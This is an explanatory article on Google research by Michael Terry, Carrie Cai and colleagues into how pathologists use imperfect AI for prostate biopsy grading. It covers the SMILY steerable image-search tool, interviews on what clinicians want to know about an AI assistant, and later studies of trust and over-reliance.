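# Michael Terry and colleagues on clinicians working with imperfect algorithms

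## The problem, the people and the studies

Michael Terry is a computer scientist who studies human-computer interaction, or how people use software, and has worked at Google since December 2015. In 2019 he, Carrie Cai and other Google researchers published two studies of pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease by examining tissue under a microscope or on a screen. In both, pathologists looked at prostate tissue with the help of AI that was useful but sometimes wrong. A third project, published in 2020, used findings from one of these studies to prepare pathologists for a test of AI-assisted biopsy grading.

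Terry and colleagues study how an expert can make good use of an algorithm that is often right, sometimes wrong and hard to inspect. A doctor can't just copy down such an algorithm's answer, because it may be wrong, and can't easily check the reasoning behind it. The doctor has to judge each answer on thin evidence, and help would be most welcome in the cases where the doctor is also unsure. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, point out that a doctor who sees an unexpected result may therefore not know whether the software has failed or they have missed something.

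### Grading a prostate biopsy

In a prostate biopsy, a doctor uses a needle to take thin cores of tissue, usually ten to twelve. A laboratory slices the cores and stains the slices with two dyes so that cell nuclei stand out from the surrounding tissue. A pathologist then decides whether there is cancer and, if so, how aggressive it looks.

Pathologists work through hard cases by comparison. Those who advised Cai and colleagues started with a hypothesis about the grade, listed the alternatives to rule out, and weighed the evidence for each. When still unsure, they looked for similar images in textbooks or online, asked a colleague, or ordered more tests. They wanted to see similar-looking images with different diagnoses, in case they had missed a possibility. One described wanting a "safety net of...what else could this look like?"

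The standard scale for aggressiveness is Gleason grading, which dates from 1966 and is based on the shape and arrangement of the glands. The original scheme had five patterns, but according to *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, an evaluation of AI explanations for this task, patterns 1 and 2 have almost disappeared from clinical use. In pattern 3, the cancer still forms separate glands with round or oval openings. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed, fused, or form a sieve-like mass, which pathologists call cribriform. In pattern 5, most of the gland structure is gone, and the cancer grows in cords, solid sheets or single cells.

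A biopsy often contains several patterns, so the pathologist scores it by adding the most common pattern and the highest of the others. If there is only one pattern, it counts twice. The most common pattern comes first, so a sample that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3+4, while the reverse scores 4+3. Both add up to seven, but the second has more of the worse pattern. In 2014, a conference of the International Society of Urological Pathology adjusted the groupings to reflect patients' prospects better and to reduce disagreement between observers. This produced five grade groups, which *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer*, a Dutch study of 35,258 patients, sets out as follows.

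| Grade group | Gleason score |
|---|---|
| 1 (least severe) | 3+3 |
| 2 | 3+4 |
| 3 | 4+3 |
| 4 | any pair that adds up to 8, such as 4+4 |
| 5 (most severe) | any pair that adds up to 9 or 10 |

Under the biopsy rule, a small amount of a higher pattern can raise a sample's group sharply. Tissue that is mostly pattern 3, with a fair amount of pattern 4 and a little pattern 5, scores 3+5 and falls in group 4. Pathologists often say "grade 3" or "grade 4" when they mean the pattern, and the search-tool paper uses the terms the same way. These grades are easy to confuse with the groups, but grade 4 in this sense can occur in any group from 2 upwards.

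Much of the treatment decision depends on distinguishing pattern 3 from pattern 4. Men with a score of 3+3 are candidates for surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and hold off treatment. Doctors generally offer active treatment to men with higher scores, but *4D pathology*, a study of how the growth patterns arise, reports that some men with 3+4 can now qualify for surveillance too, depending partly on whether their cancer shows the cribriform pattern. Still, an error of one step can lead to unnecessary surgery if the grade is too high, or leave a dangerous cancer untreated if it is too low.

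Pathologists often disagree about these grades. *4D pathology* cites a study in which 337 European pathologists reached only 56% agreement on the Gleason score, and the Dutch study found significant variation between and within laboratories. Part of the reason is that the categories are discrete but glands can be slightly fused or half fused, so pathologists have to judge where pattern 4 begins. *Persistent Homology for the Quantitative Evaluation of Architectural Features*, which proposes a mathematical measure of gland structure, attributes the disagreement to the scheme's subjectivity and adds that individual pathologists are also inconsistent with themselves.

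Pathologists disagree more about a cancer's grade than about whether cancer is present. In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six pathologists independently read biopsies from 86 men. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.90 for whether cancer was present, but about 0.7 for sorting the biopsies into benign tissue, grade group 1, and grade group 2 or above. The six were specialists in urological pathology, so agreement is probably lower in ordinary practice.

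### Networks, labels and errors

The software in all three projects relies on neural networks. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers label many images and run them through the network. A training procedure compares each output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next output closer. If training goes well, the network labels most new images correctly. Nobody writes down a rule for recognising pattern 4, so the network is hard to inspect. It contains only weights, with no list of criteria that a pathologist could read and dispute.

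Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct in both training and testing. For Gleason grading, it consists of the judgments of chosen pathologists, because no instrument can read the true grade off a slide. A network trained on one panel's labels will tend to reproduce that panel's habits, and its errors are measured as disagreements with the panel. A pathologist who grades more strictly than the panel will therefore see results that look like mistakes to them but that the published accuracy figure does not count as errors.

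Errors also come in two kinds. A false positive occurs when the network reports cancer where the ground truth has none, and a false negative occurs when it misses a cancer. Suppose two systems each examine 1,000 samples, of which 100 contain cancer. The first misses 2 cancers and raises 48 false alarms; the second misses 40 cancers and raises 10 false alarms. Each makes 50 errors, so each is 95% accurate, but a doctor should double-check the first system's positive results and be wary of the second's negative ones. Developers can often choose the balance between the two kinds of error. Many networks produce a number between 0 and 1, and developers set the threshold it must reach before the system reports cancer. A lower threshold catches more cancers but raises more false alarms.

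A network can also compare images without naming a disease. It can turn an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, and similar images get nearby coordinates. To find images similar to a new biopsy, a search tool computes the biopsy's embedding and returns the images whose embeddings are closest to it. Directions in this space can also carry meaning. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with the best-known example from word embeddings, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", although no one had taught the network about gender.

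A search tool can go wrong in a way that a grading tool cannot, because a grade can be checked against the ground truth, while similarity depends on what the pathologist is looking for. Two images may have the same stain colour and amount of connective tissue when the pathologist cares only about whether the glands have fused, and ten minutes later the same pathologist may care about something else. Researchers in image search call this mismatch between what the software measures and what the user means the semantic gap. Better training could narrow the gap, but training alone cannot determine what a particular doctor wants to compare at a given moment.

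### Trust, and trust in the right places

Trust is how far a user is willing to depend on a system. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the case at hand. For example, a grading assistant might be right on 95 of every 100 cleanly prepared slides but only 60 of every 100 overstained ones. A pathologist who accepts every answer has high trust, but on the overstained slides this is over-reliance, the habit of following the AI's advice when it is wrong. A second pathologist accepts most of its answers on clean slides and regrades the overstained ones from scratch. The second pathologist gets better results from the same tool, but might well report less trust on a questionnaire.

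Researchers who ask people how much they trust a system cannot tell from the answers alone whether that trust is calibrated. For that, they need cases where they know whether the system was right, and a record of what the user did with its advice. To calibrate their trust, users need a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and where it fails. The second pathologist has to know, or at least suspect, that stain is a problem.

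The history of computers in medicine had given the Google group reason to worry that doctors would trust an algorithm too little as well as too much. Decision support systems, which give doctors a diagnosis or information relevant to one, were not new in 2019. Cai and colleagues report that studies had shown such systems can reduce human error and improve outcomes, but that doctors had often resisted them. They write that the systems supplied irrelevant information, failed to capture the nuances of expert thinking, seemed brittle, or limited the doctor's autonomy. After a few useless results, doctors could quickly lose trust in a system and go back to their own expertise, even if it would have helped them on other cases. Opaque machine learning could make this worse. Cai and colleagues cite, among other works, a 2018 article titled *Why CAD failed in mammography* (CAD is software that marks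 suspicious spots on a scan) and a study of how clinicians decide on heart pump implants.

The authors use this short summary of other people's research to motivate their design, and do not test it. It also leaves open how far the doctors were at fault. Dropping a tool that is right most of the time may reflect poor calibration, but it may also be sensible if the doctor cannot tell the tool's good answers from its bad ones. In that case, urging doctors to be more trusting would not help much. They would need a way to tell the answers apart, either by probing the tool as they work or by learning its weak spots beforehand. Each of the two 2019 studies examines one of these approaches.

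### Terry, Cai and the group at Google

Before this work, Terry studied how people use ordinary software. His old University of Waterloo page, *About Me*, lists a doctorate from Georgia Tech and papers on how people find commands in programs with too many features and how they use online tutorials. He was an associate professor at Waterloo, in Canada, before he moved to Google's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts. An undated conference profile, Researchr's *Michael Terry*, describes him as a research scientist who co-leads Google's People and AI Research group, or PAIR, and works with Cai. Dixon and Terry (2023) signed *Responsible AI at Google Research* as the group's co-leads in May 2023. The 2025 version of *Interactive AI Alignment*, by Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. His Google Research profile, *Michael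 Terry*, gives no job title.

Cai joined Google in October 2017, after a doctorate in computer science at MIT. Her publication list includes 16 works with Terry, on subjects from pathology to songwriting and writing prompts for language models. She is the first author of both 2019 papers on pathologists, and Terry is the last. In this field the last author is often a senior researcher who guided the project, but the position does not show which ideas were his. The findings are the joint work of eleven authors on the search-tool paper and five on the interview paper.

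Terry's later writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to produce what people intend without harmful side effects, draws a little on the medical work. Terry and colleagues cite the search-tool study as evidence that users want more direct control over how a model does its work, and as an example of giving them that control by changing the embeddings behind a search. They do not cite the interviews.

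### The three cases

- May 2019: Cai and colleagues presented SMILY, a prototype search tool for pathology images that lets pathologists say which kinds of similarity matter, and compared it with a conventional search interface.
- Later in 2019: Cai, Samantha Winter, Dave Steiner, Lauren Wilcox and Terry published *Hello AI* (2019), for which they interviewed 21 pathologists about what they wanted to know about an AI assistant for prostate cancer diagnosis.
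- 2020: Steiner, Kunal Nagpal and colleagues, with Cai and Terry among them, published a reader study, an experiment in which pathologists graded prostate biopsies with and without AI, after training materials that drew on the interviews.

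## A search tool that pathologists can steer

A pathologist gives SMILY an image of tissue, and it returns similar-looking images from earlier patients, along with their diagnoses. The pathologist, rather than SMILY, grades the biopsy after comparing these images with the new case. Cai and colleagues wanted pathologists to be able to correct the search as they worked when it returned images that didn't help with the case.

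### How SMILY finds images

Google trained the network behind SMILY without any images of tissue. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes a training set of about 500 million pictures of things such as animals, trees and manufactured objects, sorted into 18,000 classes. The blog post *Building SMILY, a Human-Centric, Similar-Image Search Tool for Pathology* (Hegde and Cai, 2019) gives the figure as 5 billion pictures. During training, the network processed three pictures at a time, two from one class and one from another, and its weights were adjusted so that the two matching pictures got embeddings closer to each other than to the third.

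The same network turns a square of tissue, 300 pixels on each side, into an embedding of 128 numbers. Tissue has no correct orientation, so SMILY stores eight embeddings per square, covering its rotations and mirror images. It then ranks the stored images by their straight-line distance from the query. With this approach, the group didn't need pathologists to label thousands of slides for training, as earlier search tools had required. Those labels had also fixed in advance what counted as similar.

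To test SMILY, Hegde and colleagues had pathologists mark features such as nerves, arteries and fat on prostate slides. They scored how well the top five results matched the feature in the query. SMILY scored 62.0%, against 44.2% for an older method of describing images and 28.3% for random selection. In a second test, pathologists rated results without knowing whether they came from SMILY or random selection. For prostate cancer, a score of 50 out of 100 meant that two images agreed on whether there was a tumour but not on its grade, and 75 meant that the grades matched too. SMILY averaged 61.0 and random selection 30.0, so a pathologist using SMILY would still see a fair number of images with the wrong grade.

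A higher score would not have solved the whole problem, because what counts as similar depends on the user's aim. Hegde and colleagues argue that if the software has no information about that aim, it should return varied results.

Cai and colleagues saw the same difficulty when they developed the interface with three pathologists over several months, first with paper cut-outs and then with working software. The pathologists wanted to point at a gland and tell the system "that's the thing!" At other times they wanted it to ignore something, such as inflammation, and compare everything around it.

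### Three ways to move a query

The group built three refinement tools. They leave the network unchanged and alter only where the search starts in the embedding space.

With refine-by-region, the pathologist draws a box around part of the image, and the software uses that crop as the new query. It searches only among stored crops of similar size. The network accepts only certain proportions, so if the box is too long or too narrow, the software outlines in red the area it will use instead.

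Some features, such as a pattern running through the whole image, can't be isolated by drawing a box around them. Refine-by-example lets the pathologist pick search results that show the feature well. The software averages their embeddings and searches from that average instead of the original image. The average also preserves any unwanted features the chosen images share. One participant noticed that he kept picking images with a lot of stroma, or connective tissue, and so kept getting more of it.

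Refine-by-concept avoids this by giving the pathologist a slider for a named feature, such as fused glands. To build the sliders, the group asked pathologists which features mattered in prostate cancer, and two pathologists marked which of these appeared in each of 100 images. For each feature, a linear classifier then found the flat boundary that best separated the embeddings of images with the feature from those of images without it. In two dimensions, this boundary would be a straight line. The concept activation vector, V, points at right angles to the boundary, towards the images that have the feature. If the pathologist moves the slider to +0.5, the software replaces the query q with

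q' = q + 0.5V

and looks for the images nearest to q'.

Here is an invented example with two numbers per image instead of 128. The biopsy is at q = (0.2, 0.1), and the vector for fused glands is V = (0.6, 0.8). The database contains one image at (0.2, 0.2) and another at (0.6, 0.5). At first the nearest image is (0.2, 0.2), at a distance of 0.1, while the other is 0.57 away. Moving the slider to +0.5 leaves the biopsy unchanged but adds (0.3, 0.4) to the query, so q' = (0.5, 0.5). The image at (0.6, 0.5) now comes up first, because it is 0.1 away and (0.2, 0.2) is 0.42 away.

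The sliders needed few labels. A vector trained on 20 labelled images had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with one trained on all the labels for the same concept, where 1 means the same direction. More labels of the same kind would therefore have changed the direction only a little. This similarity does not measure whether the direction captures only fused glands.

Cai and colleagues showed an independent pathologist sets of results without naming the concept behind them. The pathologist identified most of the concepts correctly, but for fused glands also guessed three others, two of them biologically related to fusion. At its maximum, the slider sometimes returned benign stroma, because small dots in that tissue look like extremely fused glands. This error is awkward because fused glands are one of the signs of pattern 4. The group suggested including such lookalikes among the negative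 examples used to train the vector.

At the other end of the slider, users expected "less fused" to mean separate glands, but sometimes got images with no glands at all. The group fixed this by training some vectors against the opposite concept instead of a random set of images.

### Did the tools do what they promised?

Before testing SMILY as a whole, the group checked each tool separately. Pathologists rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how strongly a desired feature appeared in results with and without refinement. They did not know which results had been refined. The region test used ten images in which the important gland filled only about a quarter of the picture. The other two tests used 40 images and four features: the amount of stroma, overstaining, fused glands and tubular glands.

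| Tool | Mean rating without refinement | Mean rating with refinement | Cases in which refinement increased the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine-by-region | 2.8 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Refine-by-example | 2.8 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Refine-by-concept | 2.6 | 5.4 | 99% |

Refine-by-example did worst, and in 7% of cases it reduced the feature the pathologist wanted. In those cases the first results contained no good examples, or the chosen examples mixed several features. The ratings are good evidence that the controls work, because the raters were blinded and the differences are large. They don't show whether seeing more fused glands helps anyone reach the right diagnosis.

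### Twelve pathologists and six difficult images

Cai and colleagues recruited 12 pathologists with one to 20 years of experience after residency. Each completed a half-hour tutorial and then assessed six prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a conventional interface, which showed the nearest images in a ranked grid. Pathologists had previously disagreed about all six images. Two lay on the border between grades, two had a large irrelevant feature next to a small relevant one, and two contained a mixture of patterns.

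The participants rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis than those they found with the conventional interface (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7). They also reported less effort with SMILY (2.8 against 3.3), but no difference in frustration. In a questionnaire afterwards, they rated SMILY higher on two dimensions of trust, capability (6.0 against 4.7) and benevolence (5.8 against 2.6), which is roughly how far a system seems to serve the user's interests. They also said they were more willing to use SMILY in practice (5.6 against 2.7). All 12 preferred SMILY, seven of them "totally".

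The activity logs fit these answers. With the conventional interface, participants paged through many results, while with SMILY they usually stayed on the first page and changed the search. They often cropped first and then made finer adjustments with examples or sliders. A round with the sliders took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 86 seconds for refine-by-example, where users had to choose images and then work out whether the results had improved. Several participants used the fused-glands slider to view a range of cases between patterns 3 and 4, along with the past diagnoses of those cases, and judged where the new case belonged.

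There was no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55). If the interfaces had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still turn up more than half the time. The paper's abstract reports a preference for the new tools "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", which is stronger than the result supports. The participants made only 72 diagnoses, 36 with each interface. If they were right about 70% of the time (an invented figure) and each diagnosis was independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 21 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a considerable improvement or decline in accuracy with SMILY. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that finding subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

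Another weakness is that the study asked participants how much they trusted each system but did not check whether that trust was calibrated. Some of the increase in trust was probably deserved, since a steered search does return more of what the pathologist asks for. Trust also seemed to respond to visible failures. One participant began to doubt the system when a result looked "nothing like my grade 3". But a relevant-looking picture that points to the wrong grade is harder to spot than an irrelevant one.

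The study also compared whole interfaces, so features other than the three main tools could account for part of the improvement. SMILY also let users filter and group results by diagnosis, browse variants within a diagnosis, and see on a scatterplot how each refinement had changed the results. The labels "Version A" and "Version B" hid the systems' names, but participants could see which one had the controls. Cai and colleagues cite a 2018 study of placebo effects from control settings in discussing the risk that users will wrongly think results are improving. A comparison with sliders that did nothing would have helped to separate the value of steering from the enjoyment of feeling in control.

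### Uses the designers had not planned

The group built the tools to improve searches, but the pathologists also used them to investigate the algorithm. When surprising images came up, they looked for something in the biopsy that might explain them, such as a large benign gland at the edge. They cropped that part out and searched again. If the surprising images disappeared, their explanation had some support.

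Pathologists used the same method to decide whether they or the tool had made a mistake. One participant kept getting images of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, an abnormal growth of cells inside the glands that can precede cancer, and commented, "Now I'm questioning myself." Removing the suspected cause and repeating the search could show which part of the image had produced the result, but the pathologist still had to judge whether that part mattered medically.

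This is probably the most interesting finding in the paper, because the pathologists learned something about an opaque network without any explanation from the software. But the evidence comes from watching and interviewing 12 people, and the study did not measure how often their theories were correct. Some theories were ambitious, such as one participant's suspicion that the system was trying to imitate the human brain.

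Participants also used refinement to keep track of a diagnosis. If each round returned more similar images in the category they had in mind, they felt more confident that they were right.

### When the search agrees with the user

That last habit is risky. In the invented example above, moving the slider brought up a new image even though the biopsy hadn't changed. If that image came from a patient with pattern 4, a pathologist who already suspected pattern 4 could take it as support, even though it appeared only because the pathologist had asked for more fused glands. One participant wondered how much of the result came from "me" and "my subjective interpretation", and wanted to adjust the visual features while keeping the diagnostic categories of the results fixed.

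Cai and colleagues call this danger confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. They found no sign of worse decisions with SMILY, but this finding comes from the same small accuracy comparison. They suggest that the software could point out refinements users have not tried, or warn them when a refinement has increased the evidence for a diagnosis they are not considering. The filter by diagnosis already helps a little because it lets pathologists compare the closest images from rival categories side by side.

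A later experiment suggests that the worry is realistic. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI's estimate. The researchers modelled each final answer as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. When the two estimates were far apart, they had about equal weight, 0.47 for the expert's and 0.43 for the AI's. When they were close together and wrong in the same direction, the AI's weight rose to 0.60 and the expert's fell to 0.25. The researchers selected the two groups of cases by different rules, which makes the comparison less reliable. The effect could be stronger with a steered search, because the user helps to produce the agreement, whereas these experts had no part in producing the AI's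 estimate.

### Pathology image search since SMILY

The networks have changed most, and developers now usually train them on images of tissue. *Enhancing medical image discovery* (Philbrick, 2026) describes how Google used a pathology-specific network to make 65,802 slides searchable, and reports that searching the whole archive takes about 30 seconds. *Towards Scalable Diagnostic-Driven Whole-Slide Image Retrieval for Pathology Archives* (Liu, Wally and colleagues, 2026) compares networks first trained on everyday pictures with networks trained on pathology slides. One of the pathology networks performed best.

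Cai and colleagues predicted that steering would remain useful as algorithms improved. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The system it describes searches 137 cases of rare tumours, and either a pathologist or a second network chooses which part of the slide to search with. With the best-performing search network, and averaged across tumour types, the top five results included the right diagnosis 81.3% of the time when a pathologist chose the region and 74.7% when the second network did. Roesel and colleagues think the most likely reason for the gap is that the second network had too little training data, so the gap may shrink.

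Other researchers have tried different kinds of control. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes Impetus, a tumour-detection tool. Unlike SMILY, whose network stays fixed, Impetus retrains its model on the pathologist's labels during the work. In *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval*, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2025) combine an image with a written request, such as one for a magnified view of abnormal cells. They found that older models, which process pictures and text separately, often returned the image the user had supplied. Written requests could cover features that have no slider, but Zhou and colleagues tested their method on benchmark datasets, not with pathologists at work.

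Liu and colleagues instead built a system that predicts a diagnosis for the new slide and then keeps only the search results with the same predicted diagnosis. This makes the results more consistent and suits someone who wants more cases of a known disease. But it removes similar-looking cases with different diagnoses, which Cai's pathologists had asked for as a "safety net" when they were unsure. If the prediction for the new slide is wrong, the filter favours images that match the wrong diagnosis.

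Two newer studies measured whether searching helps pathologists reach the right answer, which the 2019 study was too small to settle. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, had four pathologists assess 50 slides unaided and then again a month later with the five most similar slides for reference. Mean accuracy rose from 51% to 81% for grading liver cancer and from 85% to 91% for finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The aided session always came second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Every pathologist became more confident on both tasks, including one whose accuracy on the lymph nodes fell from 92% to 88%. That drop is a single slide out of 25, but a trust questionnaire would miss this kind of case.

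In the larger study, *Preclinical Evaluation of an Interactive Image Search System of Oral Pathology* (Herdiantoputri, Komura and colleagues, 2025), 28 pathologists diagnosed ten cases of oral tumours with and without an interactive search tool. With the tool, the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis rose by about 12%, and the right answer appeared among their top three about 22% more often. Some of the remaining errors may have come from what the pathologists chose to search for. Both studies compared searching with not searching, so they don't show how much of the benefit or error comes from letting the doctor steer the search.

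## What pathologists want to know before using an AI assistant

The pathologists who tried SMILY learned how it behaved by changing their searches and seeing the results. A grading assistant gives pathologists less to experiment with. It marks areas of a slide as cancer and assigns them a pattern, and the pathologist has to decide whether to believe it. Cai, Terry and their co-authors asked in *Hello AI* what pathologists would want to know about such an assistant before using it.

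In a laboratory study, Terry and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer. Interviewing them at each stage is useful because people who have never worked with an AI assistant may not know what to ask about it, and seeing a prediction they disagree with can raise new questions.

Besides the reasons for particular predictions, the participants wanted to know about the model as a whole before they began using it, including its strengths and limitations, its "subjective point-of-view" and what its developers had optimised it for. Many methods for explaining AI deal only with single predictions, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Highlighting can show a pathologist which gland to look at, but not how often the network is wrong about such glands or whether the people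 who labelled the training slides would have called them pattern 4.

### Four kinds of information

In *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021) group what the pathologists wanted to know into four categories. They later built training materials around these categories.

Capabilities and limitations cover how well the assistant performs overall and on the cases that people find difficult. A pathologist might ask how it handles crushed tissue to decide whether to rely on it for the slide at hand. Cai and colleagues point out that a model may struggle with the same cases as its typical user, in which case it helps least when the user most needs it. The pathologists therefore wanted results for specific problems, such as the cribriform pattern and artefacts, which are distortions caused by taking or preparing the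 sample.

Functionality means the information the assistant uses. The obvious question is whether it has access to the patient's history. If it works only from the image, the pathologist has to decide how far the rest of the record should change its answer. Radiotherapy, for example, can change how both healthy and cancerous glands look, so a grade based on the image alone could be misleading. If the assistant does use the record, a pathologist who already suspects cancer because of a blood test might treat the assistant's positive result as independent support, even though the same blood test contributed to that result.

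An assistant's "medical point of view" means the grading habits that its network learns from its labels. Pathologists wanted to know who had supplied the ground truth and whether the assistant tended to grade higher or lower, because this affects what they should do when it disagrees with them.

Suppose a department would put 50 of 100 borderline biopsies in grade group 1 and the other 50 in group 2. A severe assistant grades all the group 2 biopsies correctly but also puts 20 of the group 1 biopsies in group 2. A lenient assistant grades all the group 1 biopsies correctly but puts 20 of the group 2 biopsies in group 1. Each agrees with the department on 80 biopsies. But the department would agree with all 30 of the severe assistant's group 1 reports, and with only 50 of the lenient assistant's 70. A pathologist who is leaning towards group 2 should therefore take a report of group 1 much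 more seriously if it comes from the severe assistant.

The design objective is what the developers were trying to achieve. They might have favoured sensitivity, the share of cancers the assistant catches, or specificity, the share of cancer-free samples it does not flag. They might also have built it to work without a doctor, or to make up for mistakes doctors commonly make. Knowing the objective helps a pathologist decide how carefully to search the tissue the assistant has left unmarked.

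During the development of Google's assistant, pathologists reacted far more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms. They could review a false alarm and dismiss it, but nothing would draw their attention to a tumour the assistant had missed. Among grading errors, some pathologists found it particularly alarming when the assistant wrongly reported pattern 5.

The best objective also depends on who will use the tool. In an interview with CAP Today, a trade magazine, the pathologist Liron Pantanowitz says that specialists at large academic hospitals often have many prostate biopsies to get through, while generalists elsewhere need help with accuracy on difficult cases. An assistant that speeds up routine work might suit the specialists but do little for the generalists.

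### The comparison with a colleague

Participants in *Hello AI* compared this with what they know about the colleagues they ask for a second opinion. Over time, they learn what standards a colleague applies and how well those standards fit their own way of diagnosing. If a colleague is quick to call pattern 4, a verdict of pattern 3 from that person is more convincing. The pathologist can make this adjustment without hearing the reasoning behind every verdict.

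The comparison with a colleague helps explain why explanations of single predictions were not enough. Pathologists know how a colleague thinks from years of shared cases, and they can use that knowledge to interpret the colleague's reason for a diagnosis. They have no such history with a new assistant. Telling them about its standards and weak spots in advance is meant to give them some of what they would otherwise have to learn case by case.

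An AI's advice can be useful even when the doctor rejects it. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of qualitative studies, found that AI advice often led clinicians to reconsider their judgment even if they disregarded the prediction. They ordered more tests, for example, or consulted colleagues. This extra work may catch a mistake, but it takes time, so its value depends on how often the AI's disagreement is justified.

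An AI assistant can make mistakes that no pathologist would make. Cai and colleagues describe how a model may mark one half of a gland as cancerous and the other as not, even though a gland is one biological structure. The network has learned to associate visual patterns with labels, but nobody has explicitly trained it on how cells grow.

A colleague who grades difficult slides well is unlikely to make an elementary mistake, so an elementary mistake is a good reason to doubt everything else that colleague says. If pathologists judge the assistant in the same way, they may stop trusting it after an elementary mistake, even on cases where it is reliable. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend warning users about these mistakes.

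The warning shouldn't lead users to think that every strange result is harmless, because how odd an error looks is a poor guide to how serious it is. The mistake may have no effect on the grade if the divided gland sits in a large area of obvious cancer, but it could matter a great deal if that gland is the only suspicious one in the biopsy.

A colleague is also likely to notice things that nobody asked about. An interviewee in an article by Charna Albert explains that a prostate algorithm trained to find and grade abnormal glands won't pick up other diseases in the tissue. A pathologist who thinks of the assistant as a colleague could take the absence of a warning to mean the rest of the slide is normal, when the software never checked it.

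### Does the requested information help?

Interviews are a good way to learn what people say they need, and they can reveal needs that developers hadn't considered, but they can't show that meeting those needs improves diagnoses. The participants may have asked for facts they would never use, or failed to ask for something important. Testing whether the information helps would mean giving it to some pathologists and not others, then comparing how well they graded the same biopsies with the assistant. Gu and colleagues (2024) mention telling users details about the AI as one recommended remedy for over-reliance, but warn that such remedies are hard to build into routine medical practice.

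A later interview study gives some reason to doubt that information is enough. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, used advice from *Hello AI* and other guidelines to write a tutorial for a system that assesses stroke patients' movements. They showed it to 12 health professionals, most of them therapists, and four students. The tutorial explained how the system worked, what data its developers had used and how well it performed.

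The researchers also tested participants' understanding by describing a new patient's movements and asking each participant to predict the system's three outputs: whether the patient had a full range of motion, moved smoothly, and compensated with other parts of the body. Three of the 16 participants got all three right, nine got two, two got one, and two got none. Most participants said they had followed the general idea, but the average was 1.8 correct answers, not much better than the 1.5 expected from guessing between two possible answers to each question. The test is a crude measure because it covered only one case.

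Participants also had trouble with performance figures. The tutorial reported F1 scores between 77% and 82%. An F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases into a single number. Most participants found it hard to say what score would be good enough. Those who named one suggested scores from 80% to 90%, and one of them didn't know whether such a score was possible. Another participant said that 70% to 80% might do if therapists made the final assessment, but that a system working independently should reach at least 95%.

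To make sense of the numbers, participants wanted to know how often therapists agreed with each other and how the system would help in practice, such as by saving time. They also asked for a trial period. Like the pathologists, they compared the system to colleagues, but emphasised how trust develops through working together. One said they would "need time to build trust with AI as we build trust with our colleagues".

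This is a reasonable objection to relying on a document read before the first case, because a trial lets users see what a stated weakness looks like in practice. But a short trial may include few of the rare cases on which the system fails, and users may not learn that it was wrong unless someone tells them the correct answer. Written information and practice with feedback would probably work better together than alone.

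Explanations of single predictions are still useful. When Lee and colleagues asked participants to rank three types of explanation, they ranked examples of similar patients as the most useful for getting to know the system, though only narrowly among the therapists. Rahman and colleagues (2026) found that explanations were critical for clinicians' initial trust in decision support tools but became less important as clinicians gained experience. *Hello AI* doesn't contradict this, since its participants wanted reasons for particular results as well as general information.

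### Needs that depend on the work

A fieldwork study published in 2024 is closer to the setting of *Hello AI*. It took place in two UK laboratories that were piloting an AI tool for diagnosing prostate biopsies. The researchers watched 11 histopathologists (the British term for pathologists who examine tissue) as they worked and discussed the tool with colleagues, and carried out 16 interviews. Much of what the researchers report about AI is what the histopathologists expected of it, so the study gives better evidence about diagnostic work than about the tool's effects.

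Several of the histopathologists' questions match the American group's list. One pathologist wanted to know whether specialists in urological pathology had helped to develop the tool, where others had validated it and what its pitfalls were. Another question was what a highlighted area means. If the tool only draws attention to tissue worth a look, the pathologist can dismiss a benign area and move on. But if highlighting means the tool has classified the area as malignant, the pathologist may feel obliged to order another stain or ask a colleague, even when the tissue looks clearly benign.

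Pathologists have to account for their decisions to colleagues and to the hospital. One worried that managers might count the cases in which a pathologist disagreed with the AI and use them in staff appraisals. This is partly a question about the design objective, but better knowledge of the model wouldn't solve the problem. A pathologist could have well-calibrated trust in the assistant and still follow its advice against their own judgment because overruling it seemed risky. They would need to know the hospital's rules for disagreement as well as the model's error rates.

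Clinicians' information needs also depend on the type of AI. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. None of the clinicians was a pathologist, and most had experience with models that predict patient outcomes. The clinicians particularly wanted to know which patients the developers had included in the training data and which they had excluded, so that they could judge whether the model applied to their own patient.

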